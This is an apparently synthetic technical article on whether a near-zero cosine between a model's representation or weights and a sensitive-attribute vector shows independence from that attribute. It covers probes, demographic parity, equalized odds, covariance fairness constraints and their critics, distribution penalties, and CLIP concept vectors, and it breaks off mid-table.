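# Cosine similarity with a sensitive-attribute vector as a measure of a model's independence from that attribute

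## What is compared, and what independence means

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers in machine learning fairness use it as a quick check on whether a model depends on a trait such as gender, race or age. The model represents each person as a vector, or list of numbers, and a researcher can look for a vector in the same space that represents the trait. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is close to zero, people often conclude that the model does not depend on the trait.

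Suppose a lender uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. An auditor builds a vector for gender, compares the model with it and reports a cosine of 0.02. The lender wants to tell its regulator that lending decisions are independent of gender, but the cosine doesn't show whether this is true. "The model" could mean the network's internal representation of an applicant or the weights that produce the decision. There are also several ways to build a vector for gender, and "independent" has four common meanings, some of which can be true when others are false.

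A *representation* is the list of numbers by which a model encodes an input internally. Other names for it are embedding and, inside a neural network, activation. A *sensitive attribute* is a trait on which decisions should not depend, and a *sensitive vector* is a vector in the representation space that someone takes to stand for that trait, however they obtained it. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

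cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For example, the two-entry representation (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Its dot product with the sensitive vector (1, 0) is 3, so the cosine is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. Its dot product with the sensitive vector (4, −3) is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is zero and the vectors are *orthogonal*, or at a right angle. The auditor's 0.02 corresponds to an angle of about 88.9 degrees.

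A cosine as small as 0.02 is limited evidence that a model is independent of the attribute. The cosine ignores length, so vectors of lengths 10 and 50 with a cosine of 0.02 have a dot product of 10, which may be enough to change a decision. Also, almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A badly chosen gender vector can therefore easily give a cosine of 0.02 even if the model depends on gender.

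### Three comparisons under one name

The auditor might have compared one applicant's representation with the gender vector. The cosine then describes that applicant, and it depends heavily on the location of the origin. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, every woman has the representation (10, 1), every man has (10, −1), and the gender vector is (0, 1). Each woman's cosine is 1/√101, about 0.10, and each man's is about −0.10. Both are close to zero, even though gender can be determined perfectly from the sign of the second entry. If the auditor subtracts the overall average, (10, 0), from every representation, the cosines become 1 and −1.

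The auditor might instead have compared the gender vector with a classifier's weights. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the representation by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and approves the applicant if the score passes a threshold. Many neural networks end in such a step. The cosine between the weight vector and the gender vector describes the lender's rule, so it is the same for every applicant. If the gender vector is the difference between the two groups' average representations, a cosine of zero means that the groups have equal average scores.

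A comparison of columns also goes by the name of cosine. Picture a table with one row per applicant. One column holds the values of a single coordinate of the representation, and another holds gender, coded 1 for women and 0 for men. These vectors have as many entries as there are people, and their cosine describes how one coordinate varies with gender across a population. If x is the coordinate and s the attribute, subtracting each column's mean before taking the cosine gives

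r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

which is the Pearson correlation coefficient. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) makes the identification in a line: Pearson correlation is the cosine of centred data.

Without the subtraction, either the cosine or the correlation can be zero while the other is large. Suppose the attribute column for two women and two men is (1, 1, 0, 0). If the coordinate's values are (4, 6, 4, 6), the groups have the same average and the correlation is zero, but the raw cosine is 0.69. If the values are (0, 0, 3, 5), the raw cosine is zero, but the correlation is −0.94 because the men have higher values than the women. *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* (Egghe and Leydesdorff, 2009) derives the general relation for columns without negative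 values. For n people, r is a positive multiple of cos − pq/n, where p and q are each column's sum divided by its Euclidean length. The correlation is therefore negative when the raw cosine is zero, and is zero only when the raw cosine is positive. An auditor who works with columns should centre them first, though even a correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation.

The covariances between the attribute's column and each coordinate's column form a vector in the representation space. For an attribute coded 0 and 1, each covariance equals π(1 − π) times the difference between the two groups' averages on that coordinate, where π is the share of people coded 1. The vector is therefore proportional to the difference between the groups' average representations, which is the most common sensitive vector.

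### Where the sensitive vector comes from

That vector is the *mean-difference vector*, the average representation of one group minus the average representation of the other. It has at least four alternatives.

| Sensitive vector | How a researcher obtains it | What else can affect its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | Subtract one group's average representation from the other's | Anything that differs on average between the groups, such as occupation |
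| Probe weights | Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and keep its weights | Noise that several coordinates share; training settings |
| First principal component of contrasting pairs | Take differences within pairs such as he/she and man/woman, and find the direction along which they vary most | The choice of pairs, and other contrasts within them |
| Text prompt's embedding | Encode a phrase such as "a photo of a woman" | The rest of the phrase |
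| Learned sensitive embedding | Train a branch of the network to predict the attribute and use its output | The training objective; the vector differs from person to person |

Contrasting pairs can yield more than one direction. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) models a representation as a part due to sensitive attributes, a part due to relevant attributes, and noise. It estimates the sensitive part by factor analysis of comparable examples, and that part may span several directions. A cosine with one of these directions does not measure alignment with the others.

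*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses learned embeddings. It attaches two small trainable branches to a frozen network, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute, so that each person has a task embedding and a sensitive embedding. During training, it penalises the squared cosine between the two. It also separately penalises statistical dependence between the task embedding and the attribute labels, so the cosine penalty is not the only one encouraging independence.

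The mean-difference vector and the probe weights both look like "the gender direction", but they can differ widely. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance of representations within the groups. The direction that best separates the groups, relative to the spread within each, is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ. The inverse covariance tilts it away from Δμ.

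A two-entry representation can show the tilt. Suppose women average 1 higher than men on entry one, and the groups have the same average on entry two. Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The mean difference is then (1, 0), while the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The cosine between these two sensitive vectors is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. Entry two carries no information about gender by itself, but it shares noise with entry one, and subtracting 0.8 times its value removes much of that noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same explanation for trained probes, where some weights serve only to cancel noise.

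Suppose the auditor tests two classifiers. The first has weights (0, 1), and its cosine is zero with the mean difference and −0.62 with the probe weights. The second has weights (0.8, 1), and its cosine is 0.62 with the mean difference and zero with the probe weights, although women score 0.8 higher on average. An auditor who is free to choose the gender vector can report zero for either classifier.

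"Probe weights" can also refer to more than one direction. In a large model the covariance matrix has thousands of rows, and researchers usually estimate it from fewer examples than that, so the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number the researcher picks. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large λ returns the mean difference, up to scale. Multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance of the representations does the same.

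*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises a more basic objection to comparing these vectors. It points out that a mean difference is a displacement from one point in the space to another, while probe weights are coefficients that turn a point into a score. Researchers store both as arrays of the same size and so treat them as the same kind of thing, but they change differently when the units change. Halving the unit of the first entry doubles all its values. The mean difference then changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the probe weights from (1, −0.8) to (0.5, −0.8). Their cosine drops from 0.78 to 0.53, although the people and the probe's predictions are the same. Comparing the two by cosine makes sense only after someone has fixed a geometry for the space.

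A classifier's weights are coefficients, so their dot product with a displacement, such as the mean difference, is the same in any units, and a zero stays zero. Their dot product with probe weights can change with the units. For example, the classifier (0.8, 1) becomes (0.4, 1) in the new units, and its dot product with the probe weights changes from 0 to −0.6. Other things being equal, this is a reason to prefer the mean difference when the comparison is with a classifier's weights.

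### Four meanings of independence

The strictest meaning is *statistical independence* of the representation from the attribute: knowing someone's gender changes nothing about the distribution of their representation. With Z for the representation and S for the attribute,

P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) for every region A of the space.

Independence requires the spread, the shape and the relations between coordinates to match across values of the attribute, as well as the averages. Nobody can confirm this exactly from a finite sample, so researchers generally test whether they can recover the attribute instead.

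Researchers run that test with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from a model's representation without changing the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) formalizes this with a model f that maps an input x to a prediction, a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g that maps f_l(x) to a guess about some property of the input. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers. *Recoverability* is how well the best probe of a stated kind predicts the attribute. Under the second meaning of independence, a representation is independent of the attribute if that probe predicts it no better than chance.

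A claim of independence has to specify the kind of probe used. If two groups have the same average but one is far more spread out, a linear probe can do little to distinguish them, while a nonlinear probe can use each person's distance from the average. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the general point that probe performance reflects both the representation and the probe fitted to it. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that "the probe is not expressive enough" (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

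Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov says some favour simple probes because a complex one may memorise its training labels or pick up features that the model never uses. Others hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. The second argument seems stronger for a claim that gender is absent. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that someone may later recover a protected attribute by using a more powerful model than the one used to hide it. A complex probe may still memorise its labels, but researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels.

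Neither of these meanings mentions a decision. The lender's regulator probably cares more about approvals, and here two standards are in common use. *Demographic parity*, which was already widespread when Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticised it, requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ this means equal approval rates, and the *demographic parity gap* is the amount by which they differ:

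gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|

Hardt and his co-authors proposed *equalized odds* as an improvement. It requires independence only among people with the same true outcome Y. For the lender, the groups must have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay (the true positive rate) and the same approval rate among those who would default (the false positive rate).

These standards can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender that approves 75% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters in each group satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 60 + 4 = 64 men and 45 + 8 = 53 women, so it misses demographic parity by 11 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ, and because a lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group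 and carelessly in the other. Equalized odds is hard to check in lending because, as Chouldechova and Roth note, nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They add that all such group statistics provide guarantees only for the average member of a group, not for any particular person.

The fourth meaning does concern particular people. It requires that *changing the attribute signal does not change the output*. One can change the signal in the input, for instance by altering an applicant's name, or inside the model, by moving the representation along a sensitive vector. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) changes it inside the model. For a person with representation z, it treats every point z + t·a with |t| ≤ ε as a similar individual, where a is the attribute vector, t is how far to move and ε is the limit on that distance. The method accepts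 any attribute vector, and the paper tries four kinds. In a related procedure for language models, called *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a vector to the activations and see whether the output changes.

For a linear classifier with weights w, adding t times the sensitive vector v to a representation h changes the score by t(w · v). If w and v are orthogonal, no one's score changes. A cosine of zero matches this meaning of independence more directly than the other three, but only for the chosen v and only if everything after the representation is linear.

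A model can have equal approval rates without being insensitive to the gender signal, and vice versa. A model that rewards uninterrupted employment might ignore every gender signal and still approve fewer women. A model that adds points to women's scores to equalize approval rates has no parity gap, but its output changes when the gender signal changes. Hardt and colleagues call both demographic parity and equalized odds "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, attribute and outcome, not on how the model produced the prediction. A probe can show that gender is recoverable from the representation but, as Belinkov stresses, not that the original model uses it.

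### From an independent representation to equal approval rates

Statistical independence of the representation does guarantee demographic parity, provided that the classifier sees nothing else. The proof in Tang and colleagues takes a few lines. Let A be the set of representations that the classifier approves. The approval rate in each group is then the probability that a member's representation falls in A, so the gap is

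|P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) − P(Z ∈ A | S = 1)|

This gap cannot exceed the largest such difference over all possible sets, which is called the *total variation distance* between the groups. If Z is independent of S, both the distance and the gap are zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for a linear rule or a deep network and at any threshold. It does not hold if the lender also uses a postcode from outside the representation, or sets different thresholds for men and women.

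The same distance limits both the parity gap and how accurately a probe can recover the attribute. With two groups of equal size and a total variation distance of δ, the best possible probe has an accuracy of ½ + δ/2. If δ is 0.1, no probe can be right more than 55% of the time, and no classifier that sees only the representation can have a parity gap above 10 percentage points. This guarantee depends on the best possible probe, so an auditor can't infer it from a linear probe that reaches 55%. A stronger probe might do better, and the true bound on the gap might be much higher.

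Equalized odds instead requires the representation to be independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. Plain independence can conflict with this condition. In the example with repayment rates of 80% and 60%, equalized odds means that the lender approves the same share t of repayers and the same share f of defaulters in both groups. The approval rates are then 0.8t + 0.2f for men and 0.6t + 0.4f for women. An independent representation forces these rates to be equal, which happens only if t = f. The lender would then approve future defaulters as often as future repayers, so its model would be useless.

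Conversely, equal approval rates do not imply an independent representation. Suppose one entry of the representation measures savings, with the same distribution among men and women, and another records gender. A classifier that gives the gender entry a weight of zero has no parity gap, but anyone can still read gender off the representation, and a new classifier built on it for another purpose could use that entry. Even a single classifier's scores can differ between groups with equal approval rates. If half of each group scores above the threshold but women's scores are more spread out, the gap is zero at that threshold and appears as soon as the lender raises the threshold.

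## A linear classifier kept at right angles to the group difference

For a linear classifier, the cosine with the mean-difference vector has an exact meaning. Suppose the lender scores each applicant by w·z + b, where z is the applicant's representation, w holds the weights and b is a constant, and approves anyone whose score is above zero. A group's average score is then w·μ + b, where μ is the group's average representation. Subtracting one group's average score from the other's cancels b:

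mean-score gap = w·μ₁ − w·μ₀ = w·d = ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos(w, d)

Let d = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the group means. If neither d nor the classifier's weight vector has length zero, the cosine between them is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average score, whatever the shape of their distributions. When the cosine is not zero, the gap in average scores also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. But a regulator counts approvals, and groups with equal average scores can have different approval rates.

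### Turning the right angle into a training constraint

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) tried to train classifiers that meet the "80% rule", a test of hiring practices that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, one group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least 80% of the other's. A lender that approves 53% of women and 64% of men passes, because the women's approval rate is 83% of the men's.

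Approval rates are awkward to train on. A small change in the weights often moves nobody across the decision boundary, so the rates stay the same and give the training algorithm no hint about which way to go. The ratio of the rates is also a non-convex function of the weights, which means that an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. Zafar and colleagues therefore constrained the covariance between the sensitive attribute s and the score:

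−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(w·zᵢ) ≤ c

This covariance equals π(1 − π) w·d, where π is the share of people coded 1. Setting c to zero forces w to be orthogonal to d. A positive c limits the mean-score gap to c / (π(1 − π)), so the same c is stricter when the two groups are closer in size. In the paper's two datasets, the smaller group makes up 32% and 5% of the people, so a c of 0.01 allows mean-score gaps of 0.05 and 0.22 respectively. The gap also depends on the length of w. Halving w and b halves both the gap and the covariance without changing any decisions, although it changes the training loss.

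The covariance is linear in w, so logistic regression or a support vector machine (a classifier with a wide-margin boundary) remains a convex problem when the constraint is added, and standard software can find the optimum. The lender needs the attribute only during training. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem, minimising the covariance while keeping the training loss within a chosen percentage of its lowest value. They intended this version for the "business necessity" clause of US discrimination doctrine, which lets an employer justify some disparity if it is the least possible.

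Their first dataset was Adult, a set of US census records in which 31% of 30,527 men and 11% of 14,695 women earn more than $50,000 a year. The second came from a bank's marketing campaign, in which 10% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 34% of all other clients took out a term deposit. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the rest and repeated this five times. They reported the results mainly as curves. As c fell, the ratio of the groups' rates rose, and on the training data it reached 100% as the covariance reached zero, often with a small loss of accuracy. A competing method that resampled the training data never reached 80%. Another, which penalised dependence in logistic regression, did about as well but needed each person's sensitive attribute to make a decision.

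To reach parity on Adult, the classifiers gave more positive predictions to women and fewer to men, whereas on the bank data they only took positive predictions away from the younger and older clients. Hu and Chen (2019) proved in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that tightening the same covariance constraint in a support vector machine can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions, and they demonstrated the effect on Adult. A smaller cosine therefore does not guarantee that the disadvantaged group is better off.

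Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, applied the idea to equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates. They compared only people whose true label is positive, such as applicants who would repay. The vector u is the average representation of these people in one group minus the average in the other. Counting mistakes would again give a non-convex constraint, so they replaced the count with a linear loss, (1 − yf)/2, where f is the score and y is the true label, coded 1 or −1. Among positive examples, equal average losses mean equal average scores, so the constraint becomes |w·u| ≤ ε. With ε = 0, w must be orthogonal to u. For k groups, there are k − 1 such conditions.

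A classifier orthogonal to d need not be orthogonal to u, because d also reflects differences among people who would default and differences in the groups' repayment rates.

### The constraint as a change of features

Donini and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can meet the condition w·u = 0 without any special training algorithm. Choose the feature i for which u has its largest entry in absolute value, and solve the condition for that feature's weight:

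wᵢ = −Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ uⱼ/uᵢ

Substituting this into the score gives

w·z = Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ (zⱼ − zᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ)

The lender can therefore replace each remaining feature zⱼ with zⱼ − zᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ, drop feature i and train an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, men average 2 units more than women on savings and 1 unit more on years in work. The new feature is years in work minus half of savings, and the groups' averages on it differ by 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as uᵢ/uⱼ, which would make the averages differ by 1 − 2 × 2 = −3.) Any linear classifier trained on the new features meets the condition. Methods for erasing an attribute from a representation also aim for this kind of protection.

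The experiments covered five datasets. The table compares an ordinary linear support vector machine with one trained on the changed features. Neither had the sensitive attribute as an input. For both, Donini and colleagues shortlisted the training settings that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy and picked the one with the smallest gap in true positive rates.

| Dataset | Prediction | Attribute | Accuracy, ordinary → constrained | Gap in true positive rates, ordinary → constrained |
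|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Normal heart rhythm | Gender | 71% → 75% | 10 → 5 points |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Ethnicity | 72% → 73% | 12 → 7 points |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 78% → 75% | 9 → 1 points |
| German | Credit risk | Foreign status | 69% → 69% | 11 → 6 points |
| Drug | Heroin use | Ethnicity | 79% → 79% | 25 → 10 points |

The constraint helped on every dataset and lowered accuracy only on Adult. Yet gaps of up to 10 points remained even though w·u was exactly zero in training. This is partly because the averages in the test data differ a little from those in the training data, and partly because groups with equal average scores can still exceed the threshold at different rates.

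### Equal average scores and unequal approvals

Suppose feature 1 is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The groups' means on feature 2 differ by 1. The classifier uses only feature 1 and accepts anyone whose value exceeds 1. Its weights are (1, 0) and the mean-difference vector is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean in group A but only half a standard deviation above it in group B, so the classifier accepts 15.9% of group A and 30.9% of group B. Group A's acceptance rate is about half of group B's, which fails the 80% rule.

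Moving the threshold changes the acceptance rates without changing the cosine. At a threshold of 0, the classifier accepts 50% of each group. At −1, it accepts 84.1% of group A and 69.1% of group B, so the advantage reverses. When two groups have equal average scores, a selective lender accepts a larger share of the group with more widely spread scores, while a lender that approves most applicants accepts a larger share of the other group.

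The cosine can also be high when the classifier accepts both groups at nearly the same rate. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the groups differ only by a shift of 0.01 along w. The weights and the mean-difference vector then point the same way, so the cosine is 1, its maximum. With group means of 0 and 0.01 and a threshold of 0, the classifier accepts 50.0% of one group and 50.4% of the other. An auditor who relied on the cosine would fail this classifier over a gap of 0.4 points after passing the earlier one, which has a 15-point gap.

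Both results follow from a formula for normal distributions. Suppose representations in each group are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. Scores are then also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ = √(wᵀΣw) in both groups. Let m be the midpoint of the two groups' average scores, measured from the threshold, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The groups' average scores are m + w·d/2 and m − w·d/2, so the difference in their approval rates is

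Φ((m + w·d/2)/σ) − Φ((m − w·d/2)/σ)

If w·d is zero, the two terms are equal at every threshold, so the groups have the same score distribution. In this setting, demographic parity holds if and only if the cosine is zero. A cosine of zero doesn't guarantee parity in the example with the 15-point gap because the groups there have different spreads.

For a cosine other than zero, the gap depends on w·d/σ, the number of standard deviations between the average scores. The gap is largest when the threshold lies midway between those averages, where it equals 2Φ(|w·d|/2σ) − 1. The same cosine can therefore occur with a small gap or a large one. For example, if the cosine is the auditor's 0.02, the weights have length 1 and the group averages are 5 units apart, then w·d is 0.1. The gap is at most 4 percentage points if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 (w·d/σ = 0.1), but it can reach 38 points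 if their standard deviation is 0.1 (w·d/σ = 1).

A classifier with a smaller cosine can even have a larger gap. In the earlier example of two entries with shared noise, a classifier with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the mean difference, and its gap can reach 38 points. The Fisher direction, (1, −0.8), has a cosine of 0.78, but it reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.6, so the gap can reach 60 points. An auditor who wants a single number for a linear classifier would do better to report w·d/σ or the correlation between scores and the attribute, since both account for the spread of the scores.

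### The criticism of linear constraints

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, made the general case against these constraints. They call the constraints linear relaxations because each one replaces a yes-or-no decision with the score used to make it. They prove that the intercept b has no effect on either constraint because it cancels, as in the mean-score formula. Changing b can therefore move the decision boundary across the data and change both groups' approval rates while the constraint remains satisfied.

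They also argue that the constraints have little effect on flexible classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier approves people with positive scores. Among 100 men, 60 score 1 and 40 score −1, while among 100 women, 40 score 1 and 60 score −1. The average scores are 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women. Raising one approved woman's score from 1 to 41 makes the averages equal, but the classifier still approves 60 men and 40 women. A linear classifier can rarely change one person's score so selectively. A classifier with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores people by their closeness to training examples, has much more freedom to do so.

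Lohaus and colleagues tested the argument on six datasets, with ten repetitions. They required perfect fairness under each constraint and chose the other settings for accuracy. The table gives their results for the covariance constraint on four of the datasets: Adult, a Dutch census, CelebA, and Communities and Crime. The CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling from labelled attributes of a photograph. Communities and Crime describes US localities rather than people. SearchFair is Lohaus and colleagues' own method.

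| Data and classifier | Parity gap, no constraint | Parity gap, covariance constraint | Mean-score gap, covariance constraint | Parity gap, SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 25 points | 21 points | 0.02 | 2 points |
| Adult, linear | 25 points | 0 points | 0.00 | 0 points |
| Adult, RBF | 21 points | 20 points | 0.02 | 1 point |
| Dutch, linear | 17 points | 3 points | 0.03 | 2 points |
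| Dutch, RBF | 16 points | 13 points | 0.07 | 2 points |
| Communities, linear | 65 points | 15 points | 0.09 | 1 point |
| Communities, RBF | 67 points | 45 points | 0.22 | 2 points |

The constraint's clearest failure with a linear classifier is on CelebA, where it reduced the mean-score gap from 0.51 to 0.02 but the parity gap only from 25 to 21 points. SearchFair reduced the parity gap to 2 points with a mean-score gap of 0.42. SearchFair's result contradicts a remark by Zafar and colleagues that equal approval rates imply a covariance close to zero in a large sample. If half of one group scores −1 and half scores 1, while half of the other group scores −1 and half scores 5, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, but their average scores differ by 2.

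The zeros for Adult are less impressive than they look, because the linear classifiers that reached them had an error rate of 24%, the same as a classifier that always predicts a low income. Without a constraint, the error rate was 19%.

SearchFair adds a convex approximation of the signed parity gap to the training loss, with a weight λ. As λ grows, the classifier typically moves from favouring one group to favouring the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the actual parity gap changes continuously with λ, so it must pass through zero when the favoured group switches. SearchFair finds that value of λ by repeatedly halving the search interval, measuring the actual approval rates at each step. The method often reduces accuracy. On CelebA, for example, the linear classifier's error rose from 16% to 19%.

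Defenders of the linear constraints can argue that they take less computation. SearchFair trains a new classifier at every step of its search, ten steps in these experiments, whereas the covariance constraint requires solving one convex problem and the method of Donini and colleagues requires only a change of features. Relaxations that follow the approval rates more closely also have problems. One leads to an optimization problem with no guarantee of finding the best solution. Another encloses the parity gap between an upper and a lower bound, but on a small artificial dataset Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both unless the permitted gap exceeded 1.13. Since a parity gap can never be larger than 1, the bounds guaranteed nothing there.

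Donini and colleagues gave their constraint some theoretical support by showing that the gap in true positive rates is at most half the gap in average scores among positive examples, plus a term Δ̂. This term is small when, in each group, the average score is close to the average of the scores' signs. Their measured values of Δ̂ ranged from 0.03 to 0.06 on the five datasets. Lohaus and colleagues reply that a small Δ̂ is hard to enforce during training because that condition is itself non-convex. After training, one can compute Δ̂, but one can also compute the actual gap, so the bound is no longer needed.

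Lohaus and colleagues accept that linear constraints are useful for simple classifiers, and their results on the Dutch data support this. They also found that choosing the training settings for fairness as well as accuracy, as Donini and colleagues did, made the constrained classifiers about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets. Choosing settings this way still failed for linear classifiers on CelebA, and it makes it hard to tell whether the constraint or the settings improved fairness. The constraint seems a reasonable way to train a linear model, but it is a poor substitute for counting approvals, which is easy once the model exists.

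### Comparing whole distributions

A mean is only one feature of a distribution. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Oneto and Chiappa (2020) observe that most fairness methods constrain means or other simple summaries, which they call restrictive and problematic. They discuss a stricter standard, *strong demographic parity*, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be independent of the attribute. The groups then have equal approval rates at every threshold, so a lender can raise or lower its threshold without creating a gap.

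Researchers still use the zero-covariance constraint, partly because full independence can be impossible to achieve. In *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They looked for combinations of features in two types of scan that correlate strongly with each other but carry no information about a sensitive attribute. Ideally, every function of the new representation would be independent of the attribute, but such a representation may not exist, so they require only that linear functions have zero covariance with the attribute. They define demographic parity as equal expected scores, and their constraint ensures this for linear scores. But the classifier that accepts 15.9% of one group and 30.9% of the other also has equal expected scores, so a model can meet this definition and still accept the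 two groups at very different rates.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalise differences between entire distributions of predictions. If p and q are the densities of the predictions in the two groups, their penalty is

D(p, q) = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

The fraction is a squared cosine, with each density treated as a vector that has an entry for every possible prediction. A cosine of 1 is the fair result here, because two densities point in the same direction only if they are identical. The penalty ranks the two worked examples correctly. For scores with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the cosine between the densities is 0.89 and the penalty is 0.22. For groups that differ by 0.01 standard deviations, the cosine is 0.99998 and the penalty is 0.00005.

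Liu and colleagues trained neural networks on five datasets and compared their own penalty with several others. One of the others penalizes the difference between the groups' mean predictions. It is the closest equivalent of the covariance constraint, although these networks are not linear classifiers. The table shows results for three of the datasets, averaged over ten splits. ACS-I is a more recent set of US census data.

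| Data and attribute | Parity gap, no penalty | Parity gap, mean penalty | Parity gap, Cauchy-Schwarz | Change in true positive rate gap, mean penalty | Change in true positive rate gap, Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 16.5 points | 1.3 points | 2.4 points | +139% | −73% |
| Adult, race | 13.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | −77% | −95% |
| COMPAS, gender | 13.2 points | 5.8 points | 1.3 points | −41% | −96% |
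| COMPAS, race | 17.2 points | 8.7 points | 1.8 points | −64% | −92% |
| ACS-I, gender | 10.3 points | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | +152% | −58% |
| ACS-I, race | 10.1 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | −39% | −82% |

With gender as the attribute, the mean penalty increased the gap in true positive rates by 139% on Adult and 152% on ACS-I. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced that gap in all six comparisons. On the parity gap, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty did better in four comparisons and the mean penalty in two. Accuracy was similar. On Adult with gender, for example, it was 85.6% without a penalty, 82.4% with the mean penalty and 83.3% with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

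Liu and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian distributions, their measure never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. They present this as an advantage, but a measure can be smaller because it is less sensitive, so the experiments are better evidence. The penalty takes more computation than a difference of means because it compares every pair of people in a training batch. It also lacks the convexity that made the covariance constraint attractive for linear models.

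## Image concepts: why orthogonal vectors can give dependent predictions

A lender that records gender can calculate the mean-difference vector, but an auditor who wants to know whether an image classifier's output depends on stripes, a smile or a person's gender often has only unlabelled photographs. Vision-language models such as CLIP encode images and text in the same space, so the auditor can instead encode the word "stripes", treat the result as a concept vector and take its cosine with the classifier's weights.

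*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) examines whether a cosine of zero means that the classifier's output is statistically independent of the concept. An encoder turns each image into a representation H, and a linear classifier computes a score Ŷ = w·H for a class such as "dog". The dot product of H with a concept vector c gives a second score, Z = c·H, which measures how much of the concept the image contains.

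If w and c are orthogonal, adding a multiple of c to a representation leaves Ŷ unchanged. The two scores can still be dependent, because real images do not differ only along c. For example, photographs with more stripes may also contain more grass, and a classifier can give weight to grass even if its weight vector is orthogonal to the one for stripes.

### Neither property implies the other

Teneggi and Sulam prove in Lemma 1 that, for representations with at least three entries, orthogonality of w and c is not equivalent to independence of the two scores. Their proof gives a counterexample in each direction.

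Orthogonal vectors can give dependent scores. Suppose the vector H is uniformly distributed over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions. Let the classifier's vector be w = (1, 0, 0) and the concept vector be c = (0, 1, 0), so the scores are the first two coordinates of H. The squares of the three coordinates add up to 1, so if the concept score is 0.8, the classifier's score must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. If the concept score is 0, the classifier's score can be anything from −1 to 1. The scores are therefore dependent, even though the cosine of w and c is zero. The correlation between the scores is also zero, because the classifier's score is distributed symmetrically around zero at every concept score.

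This example shows that orthogonal vectors can give dependent predictions, but it gives little reason to worry about real classifiers. On a sphere in d dimensions, the correlation between the squares of the two scores is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 in three dimensions but only about −0.001 in 768, a common size for image representations.

The other half of the proof constructs independent scores from vectors that are not orthogonal. Let c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6, and suppose a population consists of four equally common images:

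| Representation | Concept score | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
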